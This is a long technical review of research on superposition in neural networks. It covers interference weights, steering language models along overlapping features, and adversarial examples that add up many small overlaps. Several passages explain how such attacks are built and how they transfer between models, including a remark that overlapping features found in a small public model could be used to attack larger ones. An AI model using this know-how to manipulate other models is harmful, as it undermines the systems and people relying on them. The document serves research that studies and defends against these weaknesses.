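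Their definition of interference includes irrelevant weights as well as harmful ones, and most of the weights they removed are not spurious associations in any important sense. To study harm, they measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, each over a billion tokens. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were overwhelmingly helpful. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

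In a larger random sample of 7,765 weights, about 48% had a helpful effect on average and 13% had no effect. About 40% had a harmful effect on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Added together, the helpful effects were about 13 times as large as the harmful ones.

Compression may not be responsible for all of this harm. The model's loss was still falling when the researchers stopped training, so longer training might have corrected some of the harmful weights. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others. A weight can therefore represent a real pattern in the data and still look harmful in some contexts.

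Even after this filtering, the model remained hard to interpret. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpful effect would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is still more than twice as many weights as the original model has. Keeping 99% would take 13.6%. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for describing the model. Some of the transcoder's features were still polysemantic, and the attention heads probably were too.

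### Larger models and alignment

A one-layer model with 2.9 million weights is tiny by current standards, and the method does not scale well. A model with ten million learned features could have up to 100 trillion virtual weights between them, too many to remove one at a time. Large models have shown only hints of the same effect. Turner and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, many virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic's researchers suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence.

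Olah and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. For alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match those its developers intended, they think it quite likely that researchers can ignore interference weights, or at least that real weights matter much more. They consider interference weights essentially noise because these weights do not help the model reduce its loss.

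They say that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they are not fully convinced of it. They also ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary and to have low confidence in its claims. The later study does not settle the question, because it measures harm on text like the model's training data. A connection that other paths outweigh on that text could have a larger effect on an unusual input that makes the connection's target more likely.

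## Activating one concept to raise an unrelated one

A weight between two unrelated concepts may have no visible effect, because other paths through the model can outweigh it. Researchers can test whether one concept raises another by activating the first inside a model and measuring the change in the second. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, did this with thousands of pairs of learned features that seem unrelated but have overlapping directions. It is the most direct test so far of whether such overlap lets one concept prime another.

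### Choosing pairs that overlap but seem unrelated

The experiments used two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Neuronpedia, a public library of learned features, had sparse autoencoders for all the main parts of every layer in both models. Each autoencoder has 32,768 entries, and the overlap between two entries is the cosine similarity of their directions.

The researchers measured how related two features are by comparing short descriptions of them, which GPT-4o-mini had written from the texts that activate each feature most. Another model turned each description into a vector, and the relatedness score was the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The researchers then grouped similar features into clusters and paired only features from different clusters. They repeated the tests with four similarity cut-offs, from 0.40 down to 0.15. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 89.6%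 of all pairs scored below 0.40, so the loosest cut-off excluded few pairs, while only 14% scored below 0.15.

For each target feature, they sampled other features in five ranges of overlap, from 0–0.1 to 0.4–1. The main test covered 180 targets in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small, with about 15 other features per target.

Overlaps of 0.4 are much larger than crowding requires. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions. By the Welch bound, 32,768 directions in that space must include at least one pair that overlaps by about 0.044, and random directions typically overlap by about the same amount. If all the directions were random, the chance that even one of the 537 million pairs overlapped by more than 0.4 would be at most about two in a billion. Something else must have produced these pairs. They could reflect patterns in the training text, errors in the autoencoder, or a component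 that many directions share.

A shared component doesn't necessarily cause interference, because a readout can cancel it, as in the construction by Garg and colleagues. Gong and colleagues compared only the directions in which features are written. They did not measure how much one feature's write direction overlaps with the direction a later layer uses to read another.

### Measuring the shift

The main outcome is how far the model's next-token predictions move toward the target feature. The researchers listed the tokens that activate the target to at least 80% of its maximum. They then compared the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and scored every token in the vocabulary by its similarity to the closest token on the list. The model's alignment with the target is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

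Suppose the target is a feature for London, and "London" scores 1, "Paris" 0.6 and "the" 0.1. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, its alignment is 0.1 + 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.29. If an intervention moves five percentage points of probability from "the" to "London", the alignment rises to 0.335, an increase of about 16%.

This measure gives credit for words that are close to the target, including some with the opposite meaning. In one published example, the target was expressions of sadness and the sentence was "After hearing the bad news, she felt incredibly". The intervention raised "grateful", "blessed" and "excited", and it lowered "bad" and "guilty". Words for opposite emotions often have similar vectors, which may be why this counted as a success. The researchers also report a stricter measure, which adds up the probabilities of only the tokens on the target's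 list.

Two other choices favour large effects. The researchers told a language model to write test sentences in which the target token would be a natural next word. As the analysis of interference weights showed, a false connection has the most influence when its target is already fairly likely. They also tried a range of steering strengths for each sentence and kept the best result. If the random features used for comparison went through the same search, comparisons between overlap levels are still fair, but the absolute effects are overstated.

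The strengths also ranged from −20 to 20, and a negative strength suppresses a feature. Some of the successes may therefore show that suppressing one concept raises another, which is not priming.

### Steering along an overlapping feature

Steering along an unrelated feature moved both models' predictions toward the target, and it worked better the more the two features overlapped. This held when Gong and colleagues controlled for how similar the features' descriptions were. For example, when Pythia-70M was given "In the next week, we will go to", steering along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and of "London" by 1.2. Surnames and cities are somewhat related, though, since both are capitalised proper names.

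The effect on the main measure was roughly a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 Small. This seems to be partly because many target directions in that model have little effect on its output even when researchers steer along them directly. Removing such targets made the effect about 100 times larger in GPT-2 Small and five times larger in Pythia-70M. A smaller test on a third model, Gemma-2-2B, gave an effect between the two. The three models had similar results on the stricter measure.

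The link between overlap and steering effect is strong evidence that the dictionary directions correspond to something the models use. It is weaker evidence about why the directions overlap. Moving activations along one direction also moves them along the other in proportion to the overlap, so steering should work better at high overlap whether the network placed the two features together by accident or learned to do so from its data.

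### Steering with vectors computed from text

The researchers also steered with token gradients, which are vectors computed from the model's response to the token that most strongly activates a feature. The dictionary affects these vectors only through the choice of text. Steering with them had about ten times the effect of steering along dictionary directions.

With this method, however, overlap made little difference. Vectors from low-overlap features worked about as well as those from high-overlap features, and the target feature's own vector did worse than those of unrelated features. If overlap with the target caused the effect, the target's own vector should have worked best. Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients do not follow the overlaps in the dictionary, and that the dictionary's features are partly arbitrary. They may well be right, but the stronger of the two steering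 methods still does not support the claim that overlap causes the effect.

This also weakens the evidence from larger models, because the researchers steered them with token gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector from text about "the world and its various aspects" raised the probability of "Switzerland" by 16 percentage points in a sentence recommending a holiday destination. They report that a vector from a single highly overlapping feature could bring relevant words into this model's top ten predictions more than 95% of the time. But the results from the small models give no reason to think that features with low overlap would have done worse.

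Large vectors can also impair a model's general performance. To check, the researchers cut the strength of 174 location vectors to a quarter and tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell with 149 of the vectors and rose with 25. The average drop was 2.77%, from a baseline of 77.2%. Some vectors lowered accuracy by less than 1% and still changed predictions. One of these, from a feature for numerical data, made "Paris" the third most likely word to follow "She always dreamed of owning a small cafe in", with a probability of 13%. The researchers say that vectors at full strength probably impaired the model substantially.

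### Unrelated words before a sentence

Putting words in front of a sentence is closer to priming as defined here, because it changes the model's activations only through text. Gong and colleagues chose words that strongly activate features that overlap with a target category, such as locations, but seem unrelated to it. They put these words in front of sentences and counted how often a word from the target category appeared in the model's top 30 predictions.

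The effect was much smaller than with steering. In Llama-3.1-70B, location words reached the top 30 in 28.2% of cases after unrelated words with high overlap, compared with 24.5% after random words and 37.2% after words about locations. The increase over random words was a little under a third as large for the high-overlap words as for the words about locations.

| Target category | Relevant words | Unrelated words, high overlap | Random words | Gain over random (points) |
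|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% | 3.7 |
| Emotions | 51.5% | 44.9% | 40.4% | 4.5 |
| People | 46.3% | 21.9% | 19.6% | 2.3 |
| Animals | 49.3% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 1.4 |
| Colours | 76.9% | 19.1% | 18.4% | 0.6 |
| Times | 78.3% | 36.9% | 37.7% | −0.8 |

*How often words from the target category reached the top 30 predictions of Llama-3.1-70B, as reported by Gong and colleagues.*

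The researchers tested eight categories. They describe the effect as generalising well for three of them (locations, numbers and scientific terms) and report the other five in an appendix. Testing those five categories in five models gave 25 comparisons between high-overlap words and random words. The high-overlap words did significantly better in 12, better but not significantly in four, and worse in nine. They did better than words with lower overlap in 18 of the 25, but by less than one percentage point in seven of those.

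The results for animals are particularly hard to explain by overlap. High-overlap words did worse than random words in the two small models, the only ones in which the researchers had measured overlap, but better in all three larger models. In Gemma-2-9B, animal words were less likely to reach the top 30 with words about animals than with random words, so random text is evidently not a neutral baseline in every model.

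High overlap is also common. In Pythia-70M, about 73% of the vocabulary outside the location words strongly activates at least one feature that overlaps with a location feature by more than 0.2 and has an unrelated description. Of the 10,185 tokens linked to features with high overlap, 9,535 were also linked to features with medium overlap, and removing these left 650. The remaining words are therefore an unusual subset of the vocabulary, and they may differ from random words in other ways, such as how common they are or where they usually appear in a sentence.

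### Neurons with connections to hundreds of features

The fourth kind of intervention changed single neurons. Gong and colleagues counted how many clusters of features each neuron was strongly connected to, then suppressed or amplified the neuron and measured the shift toward those features. Among strongly connected neurons, more than a third were connected to only one or two clusters, while a few "super-neurons" were connected to more than 500.

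Neurons with more connections generally had more influence on the output. Amplifying the super-neurons had a very large effect, but turning them off had less effect than turning off neurons with few connections. The suppression result fits Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that disabling neurons that respond to both meanings of a word hardly affects predictions.

The experiment amplified super-neurons to as much as 20 times their normal activation, a level that ordinary text would rarely if ever produce. It shows that they can change many features at once when strongly amplified. Turning them off had only a weak effect, which suggests that the model does not rely on them much for ordinary text and that they are unlikely to be a major source of everyday priming.

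### Transfer between models

Gong and colleagues stated on a conference slide that superposition in large language models "is NOT random." They found many pairs of unrelated features that overlap in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which different organisations trained on different collections of text. Words and vectors based on such overlaps also affected larger models from Meta and Google. If networks packed unrelated features together arbitrarily, separately trained models should have different overlapping pairs, just as Olah and colleagues' toy networks had different interference weights.

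They argue that the result challenges theories in which polysemanticity is an accident of training, such as the chance sharing that Lecomte et al. found. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because chance sharing concerns single neurons, while the transfer result concerns directions spread over many neurons. The study also looks only at pairs that two models share, so it leaves out overlap found in just one of them, as arbitrary overlap would be. It can therefore show that some overlap is not random, but not how much is random.

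The evidence is also less direct for the larger models. The researchers had no dictionaries for these models, so they could not check whether the same pairs overlap there. Instead, they compared activation patterns to estimate where a pair might be located. They list three recurring pairs, one of which links medical and cellular biology to punctuation patterns. These pairs may not be typical, because the researchers found them by starting with the most effective tests and tracing the words back to features.

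It is also unclear whether every word used on the larger models came from an overlap found in both small models. The main text describes features found in both, but the appendix says that the word lists combined the two models' lists, so a word could have qualified because of an overlap in only one.

The two Llama models allow a rough test of whether the effect shrinks as layers get wider, since the 70B model's layers are twice as wide as the 8B model's. Averaged over the five categories in the appendix, the gain from high-overlap words was 0.7 percentage points in the 8B model and 1.6 in the 70B model, even though arbitrary overlap should be weaker in wider layers. But the larger model may also store more features, and the gain varied widely between categories.

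We would expect transfer if both models had learned the same associations from similar text. Transfer would then be some evidence that an association isn't spurious, since a spurious one should change from one training run to another.

### Looking for hidden relations

To check whether the shared pairs are unrelated, Gong and colleagues asked two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, to look for a connection. For each of 459,229 pairs, they gave the models a description of each feature and the five texts that activated it most. The instructions allowed loose connections, with "boat" and "sand" as an example of a related pair because both bring the beach to mind.

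At least one of the models found a relation in 27.7% of pairs. GPT-5-mini found one in 26.8% and DeepSeek-V3 in 9.5%, and the reported agreement between them implies that both found one in about 8.6%. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.41 for pairs from Pythia-70M and 0.22 for pairs from GPT-2 Small. The 27.7% figure therefore depends heavily on which model judged the pairs.

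The published examples match the innocent sources of association described earlier:

- **Co-occurrence.** A feature for the effects of imprisonment overlaps with one for statistics, and texts about prisons often contain statistics.
- **Shared meaning.** A feature for "dear" in affectionate contexts overlaps with one for sacred things, and both concern what people value deeply.
- **Shared wording.** A feature for playing cards overlaps with one for economic studies, because "Card" is also an economist's surname.

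None of these would be a spurious association in the sense used here. Both models labeled other pairs, such as "New Guinea" and file compression, as unrelated. They gave the same label to Beethoven and expressions of frustration, although Beethoven was famous for his temper, so some of the pairs labeled unrelated may have a real link.

The 27.7% share is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models would find a relation between features that do not overlap. The researchers therefore made 3,800 matched comparisons. Each compared a pair of features with an overlap above 0.4 to a pair from the same layer with an overlap below 0.1 and almost equally similar descriptions. GPT-5-mini judged the overlapping pair more related in 64.3% of comparisons, while guessing would give about 50%.

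This result is the best evidence in the study that overlap follows real relations that the similarity score misses. It also suggests how often a language model can recognise them. If GPT-5-mini picked the overlapping pair whenever it saw a relation and guessed otherwise, about 29% of overlapping pairs would need a visible relation for it to score 64.3%. That is close to the 27.7% from the direct search, though the calculation assumes that the matched pairs had no visible relations.

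### Arbitrary or structured overlap

These results may mean that the models store unrelated concepts in overlapping directions, and that something about training makes the same overlaps appear repeatedly. If so, the associations would be spurious but stable, and an attacker could find them in a small public model and use them on a larger one. Gong and colleagues treat this as a security risk and withheld their catalogue of shared pairs.

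Alternatively, the models may have learned real relations that the descriptions failed to capture. A description of a few words, based on a feature's strongest examples, can easily be wrong. For example, Neuronpedia labels the very general GPT-2 feature that Ait Hou and Hwa examined "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Comparing that label with another feature's would reveal almost nothing about whether the two features were related. Gong and colleagues got similar results when they tested DeepSeek-V3's descriptions on one layer, but DeepSeek-V3 and the model that wrote the original descriptions used the same kind of examples and could have missed the same things.

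On their conference slide, Gong and colleagues take a position between the two. They write that the overlaps reflect stable semantic associations that are not fully intelligible, and that much of what language models learn cannot easily be put into words. This is possible, but failing to find a relation is not evidence of a hidden one, because we would also find nothing if there were no relation. Olah, Turner and Conerly, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, instead regard the weights that result from overlap as essentially noise.

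Prieto and colleagues found learned overlap between co-occurring words, which suggests how both readings could be partly right. They point out that this overlap helps only when an input has the same correlations as the training data. On other inputs, the contributions from neighbouring features no longer match the signal well. Steering creates this mismatch because it activates one feature without the others that normally accompany it. A relation useful in ordinary text could then look like a strange association in an experiment.

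Researchers could separate these explanations by searching the training text for each pair, which is possible for Pythia because its training data are public. They could also remove the influence of shared words. Ait Hou and Hwa found that word identity occupies a small part of activation space in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. Removing 20 dimensions, at most 1% of the total, cut the extra similarity between different meanings of the same word by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. If the overlap between playing cards and the economist Card disappeared after the same removal, shared wording would explain it. If the overlap between "New Guinea" and file compression remained, it would be a better candidate for a spurious association.

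### Changing the overlap itself

No one seems to have independently replicated the study, and a replication would take more work without the catalogue of shared pairs. The closest related experiment has an important advantage because the researchers changed the amount of overlap instead of choosing among pairs that already differed in overlap.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, begin with the geometry of steering. If someone raises feature j by δ, the reading of every other feature k changes by δ times their overlap. The squared changes add up to

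δ² Σ (wⱼ · wₖ)²

They prove an upper limit on the average difference between the model's output and the output a perfectly isolated change would produce. The limit grows with this sum and includes a term for interference that was present before the change. Reducing overlap therefore lowers the limit, but more overlap does not always cause more spillover.

To test the idea, researchers took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 entries and trained it further with a penalty on overlap between its directions. They placed it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and trained the rest of the model to work with it. They then replaced the feature for one man's first name with the feature for another while the model solved maths problems. They ran 3,960 tests, using 12 names and 30 problems.

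The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well in both cases. When the feature for "Mike" was replaced with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still calculated the right number of pages in his letters. The model had turned an unrelated concept into a name that suited the sentence, so the result of an intervention depended on the context as well as the feature.

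The results for spillover are less consistent. On average, 76.3% of the original answer remained after the name change with no penalty, compared with 74.6% and 73.0% under the two weaker penalties and 77.3% under the strongest. The mix of active features also changed more under the weaker penalties than with no penalty, and less only under the strongest. If overlap were the only factor, every reduction in overlap should have reduced spillover. Miller and colleagues call the results for the weaker penalties inconclusive.

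First names are also closely related concepts, so this experiment measures how cleanly researchers can replace one with another, not whether an unrelated concept becomes more likely. Researchers could test that by applying the same method to the pairs Gong and colleagues found. They could reduce the overlap between two apparently unrelated features, retrain the model on ordinary text, and check whether one still raised the other. If the association disappeared, it probably depended on the overlap. If it remained, it would need another explanation, such as a connection the model learned from its data.

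## Adversarial inputs that add up many small overlaps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, although the correct answer stays the same. In image recognition, the change is usually too small for a person to notice. Attackers typically calculate which small adjustment to the pixels would increase the model's error fastest, make it, and repeat, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

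If overlap lets unrelated concepts increase one another's activation, adversarial examples should show the largest effects, because an attacker can use many overlapping features at once. Gong and colleagues mostly tested one such feature at a time.

### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a feature is absent from an input, and 20 other features each overlap with it by 0.05. If one of the 20 is active at strength 1, the absent feature's reading rises by only 0.05, which a small negative bias would remove. If all 20 are active at that strength, it rises by 20 × 0.05 = 1, as if the feature were fully present.

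Natural inputs almost never contain such a combination. If each of the 20 features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all 20 are active together on one input in 10⁴⁰. Positive and negative overlaps also largely cancel on natural inputs. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by raising the features with positive overlaps and lowering those with negative ones, so that every change pushes the reading in the same direction.

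How much this helps depends on the limit on the attack. Call the overlaps o₁, o₂ and so on. If the attacker can change each feature by at most c, the reading can rise by

c × (1 + |o₁| + |o₂| + …)

where the 1 comes from changing the target feature directly. In the example this is 2c, so overlap doubles the effect. Researchers often limit the total size of the change instead, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If that limit is η, the reading can rise by

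η × √(1 + o₁² + o₂² + …)

With 20 overlaps of 0.05, the reading can rise by 1.025η, only 2.5% more than it could without overlap. Thousands of small overlaps have a larger effect. With 22,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the reading can rise by about 4.8η.

Both formulas assume that the attacker can change every feature separately. This is true in toy models, where the features are the inputs. Someone attacking an image classifier controls only the pixels and may be unable to produce the ideal combination of features. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can add up again.

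### Attacks on the original toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in their toy model in 2022. They used the network's overlaps to calculate the best attack on each feature, limited to a tenth of the average input's size, and then chose the attack that did the most damage. The network's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

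The second formula explains much of this match. For features of length one, the expression under the square root is 1 divided by the feature's capacity, which is its share of a dimension. If we ignore the bias and the ReLU, the best attack therefore causes a squared error in a feature of η² divided by that feature's capacity. Capacity falls as more features share each dimension, so crowding and vulnerability to this attack are nearly the same quantity. The experiment shows that training produces overlaps an attacker can use, but the closeness of the match is little additional evidence.

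Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. With the same kind of attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between features per dimension and vulnerability, which the formula again largely explains. Their main test is more informative because it used a standard attack that follows the direction in which the error rises fastest, without calculating anything from the overlaps. Vulnerability still generally rose with superposition, but it dropped sharply when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The drop may occur because the ReLU removes the negative interference within a pair.

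Both studies increased superposition by making features sparser, which also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, because an attack has fewer ways to affect the output when fewer features are active.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Knowing which features overlap should also let researchers predict which changes an attacker will make. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a task where each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after every attack,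 and they counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer had not changed.

This small example is adapted from one of theirs. Classes 1, 2 and 3 have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the network uses the same directions to read them. An input with evidence of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2 gives those classes scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the network correctly chooses class 1. If we add 0.1 of evidence for class 3, the two scores become 0.53 and 0.57. The network now chooses class 2, although the input still contains the most evidence for class 1. This is priming in the strict sense, because nothing in the task makes evidence for class 3 a reason to choose class 2.

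If class 3's direction were (0.71, 0.71), the same change would raise both scores equally and would not help the attack. Both versions store three classes in two dimensions, so counting features per dimension would not distinguish them.

The general formula follows from the difference between two scores. Let E be the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and let w₁ and w₂ be the directions that read classes 1 and 2. An input change δ moves the activations by Eδ, which raises the score of class 2 relative to class 1 by

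(w₂ − w₁) · Eδ

For a given total size of change, this is largest when δ is proportional to Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁). In the trained networks, each input's direction was close to the readout direction of its class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to that class's overlap with w₂ − w₁.

Attacks found by ordinary search closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random changes. However, Shi and colleagues note that the formula would give the best attack on a linear network even if no directions overlapped. The match therefore shows that the search finds the best attack, but other experiments are needed to show that overlap makes the attack possible.

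Stevinson and colleagues ran three such experiments. In the first, they gave the layer as many neurons as there were classes. The network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because the only way to change the network's answer was to change which class had the most evidence. In the second, they kept one class perpendicular to the others in a crowded layer, and attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

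The third experiment kept the width at two and increased the number of classes from two to eight. Accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. At a width of five, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5% as the number of classes rose from five to 20. Overlap may not explain all of this decline, because adding classes also tends to narrow the gap in evidence between the top two, which makes the answer easier to flip.

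### When the same attack works on another network

Attacks on one network often work on others. If overlap is responsible, attacks should transfer only between networks with similar overlaps. Rotating all the directions in a layer together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues changed the training data to vary how similar the overlaps were across networks with different random starting weights. When evidence for different classes appeared independently, the networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours often appeared together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

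The data determined which features shared space, so the errors in this last group of networks were almost the same in every training run. These errors were still spurious, because evidence for one class was never a reason to choose another. The overlaps that Gong and colleagues found in two language models could also come from the data.

### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers do not know all the features in a classifier with many layers, but the last layer's weights show which direction the network uses to read each class. Stevinson and colleagues used these directions to study vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They placed a narrow layer before the final scores and trained the networks on sets of small photographs, including the ten-class CIFAR-10.

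One attack that made a classifier label a picture of a truck as a "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects, excluding the original and target classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

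Some of this correlation is unavoidable. The last layer is linear, so any change in the activations shifts every class score by an amount that depends on that class's direction. In two dimensions, an attack has few ways to move from "truck" to "car" without affecting other classes. The results therefore show how the class scores change during an attack, but not that the attack would have failed without overlap.

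Low accuracy does not explain the pattern. With two dimensions, the vision transformer classified only 59% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but ResNet-50, another type of network, still classified 94.5% correctly. ResNet-50's correlation was 0.80 with two dimensions and 0.33 with ten.

A narrow layer is not necessary either. When the researchers removed it and strengthened the penalty on large weights, the activations used fewer of the 384 dimensions. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from about 29 under the weakest penalty to six under the strongest, while the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

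These classifiers developed similar overlaps even when they started from different random weights, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions. An attack that raises the "dog" score for a picture of a cat may therefore exploit a real resemblance. When Stevinson and colleagues instead started from a network already trained on millions of other images, the arrangement of directions differed between runs. That network classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so confusions between similar classes no longer shaped the arrangement.

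### Patterns that people cannot see

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises it as the claim that models rely on patterns that predict the correct label in ordinary data but that a small change can destroy. For example, a faint texture that people never notice might be more common in pictures of dogs. Adding that texture to a picture of a cat would give the model real evidence for "dog". The association between the texture and dogs would not be spurious, because the training data support it.

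The main evidence comes from training a network on deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a classifier would misclassify them, then labeled each image with the classifier's wrong answer. A new network trained on these images classified ordinary images correctly. We would expect this if the alterations contained patterns that really predict the label.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that overlap could also explain the result, because an attack activates combinations of features that are useful in themselves. This seems less convincing. If the attack relied on overlaps peculiar to the first network, there would be no reason to expect a new network to learn anything from them that helps with ordinary images. The explanation works only if both networks have similar overlaps, which Gorton and Lewis did not test.

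| Question | If overlap is the cause | If hidden patterns are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| What does the change add to the image? | Weak signs of many features, most of them unrelated to the target | Real evidence for the target that people do not notice |
| What happens if the layer is wider and stores the same features? | Attacks become harder | Little changes |
| When does an attack work on another network? | When its features overlap in the same way | When it has learned the same patterns |
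| Do the training data support the association? | No | Yes |

*Predictions that follow from each explanation in its simplest form.*

The two explanations are compatible. A network could store a faint but useful pattern in a direction that overlaps with many others, and an attacker could then change the pattern itself, the features that overlap with it, or both. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be hard or easy to attack, depending on whether its direction is perpendicular to the directions that determine the answer or overlaps with them.

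Small changes to an input can also add up when no features overlap. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a network has only one feature and reads it using weights of equal size on all these numbers, with the weights forming a vector of length one. Changing each number by 2/255 of its range, the limit in many of these experiments, can shift the reading by √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43. Stevinson and colleagues trace this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) and argue that overlap determines which directions are sensitive.

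### Whether robust training reduces superposition

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by including attacked inputs, with their correct answers, in the training data. If overlap causes vulnerability, this training should reduce overlap. It did in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, but superposition disappeared only when the attacks were 80% as large as the inputs. Gorton and Lewis also found fewer features per dimension after adversarial training. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the network trained without attacked inputs.

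Elimadi used the same toy model to test which features adversarial training removes. The data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. At every level of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, an ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training removes the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

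The result is less surprising than the exact match suggests. Judging from the published settings, the attacks were roughly five to eight times as large as an active weak feature, so an attacker could easily erase one or create a false one. Storing these features under such attacks would help the network little, however it arranged them. In this experiment, "fragile" means only "weak", since the network reconstructs its inputs and has no labels to predict. The 30 remaining features still outnumber the 20 dimensions, so some overlap remains.

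In networks trained on images, researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they cannot think of another cause. Another possible cause is that the activations of robust networks vary along fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

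In the last stage of ResNet18, a strong attack increased the average number of active autoencoder entries from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks weakly activate many features. A weaker, one-step attack increased it only to 128. The autoencoders may also respond differently to attacked images simply because such images are unusual.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase the number of features. They measured each autoencoder entry's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and calculated an effective number of features:

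F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two entries with equal shares count as two features, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Bereska and colleagues treat a layer as being in superposition when F, the feature count, is greater than the layer's number of neurons.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F when networks had to distinguish only two classes of images, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten classes. Among single-layer networks, those with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained features even with ten classes. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, whereas one with little capacity has to drop features.

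This pattern may explain part of the disagreement. Gorton and Lewis studied classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and a harder task should make a reduction more likely. The two studies also measured different things. F depends on how evenly activation is spread over the autoencoder's entries, not on how much their directions overlap. If F doubles in a wide layer but stays below the number of neurons, the features' directions could still be perpendicular. The increases in F contradict the claim that robust training always leaves a network with fewer features, but they do not show that robust networks have more interference.

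### How common the mechanism is

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and overlap may be the main weakness only in networks with few neurons relative to the concepts they encode. Gorton and Lewis go further and consider it a serious possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples.

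The CIFAR-10 experiments give a reason to doubt that overlap between class directions is the main weakness, because reducing it did not make the networks much harder to fool. When Stevinson and colleagues widened the layer before the class scores from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Guessing would give 10%. The attacks eliminated about 80% of the correct answers in the narrow networks and 85% in the wide ones.

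Gorton and Lewis conclude from these figures that the vulnerability to attacks is not just the general fragility of a small network, because accuracy on images with ordinary defects, such as blur and noise, rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. That conclusion is fair, but it does not show that overlap causes the vulnerability. The features responsible could overlap in earlier layers, where the experiment did not measure them. To test whether overlap is the cause, researchers would need to reduce it throughout an ordinary classifier and then attack the classifier again. Gorton and Lewis could not do this with ResNet18 because they had no method for controlling superposition in a real network.

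## Irrelevant words that change a model's answers

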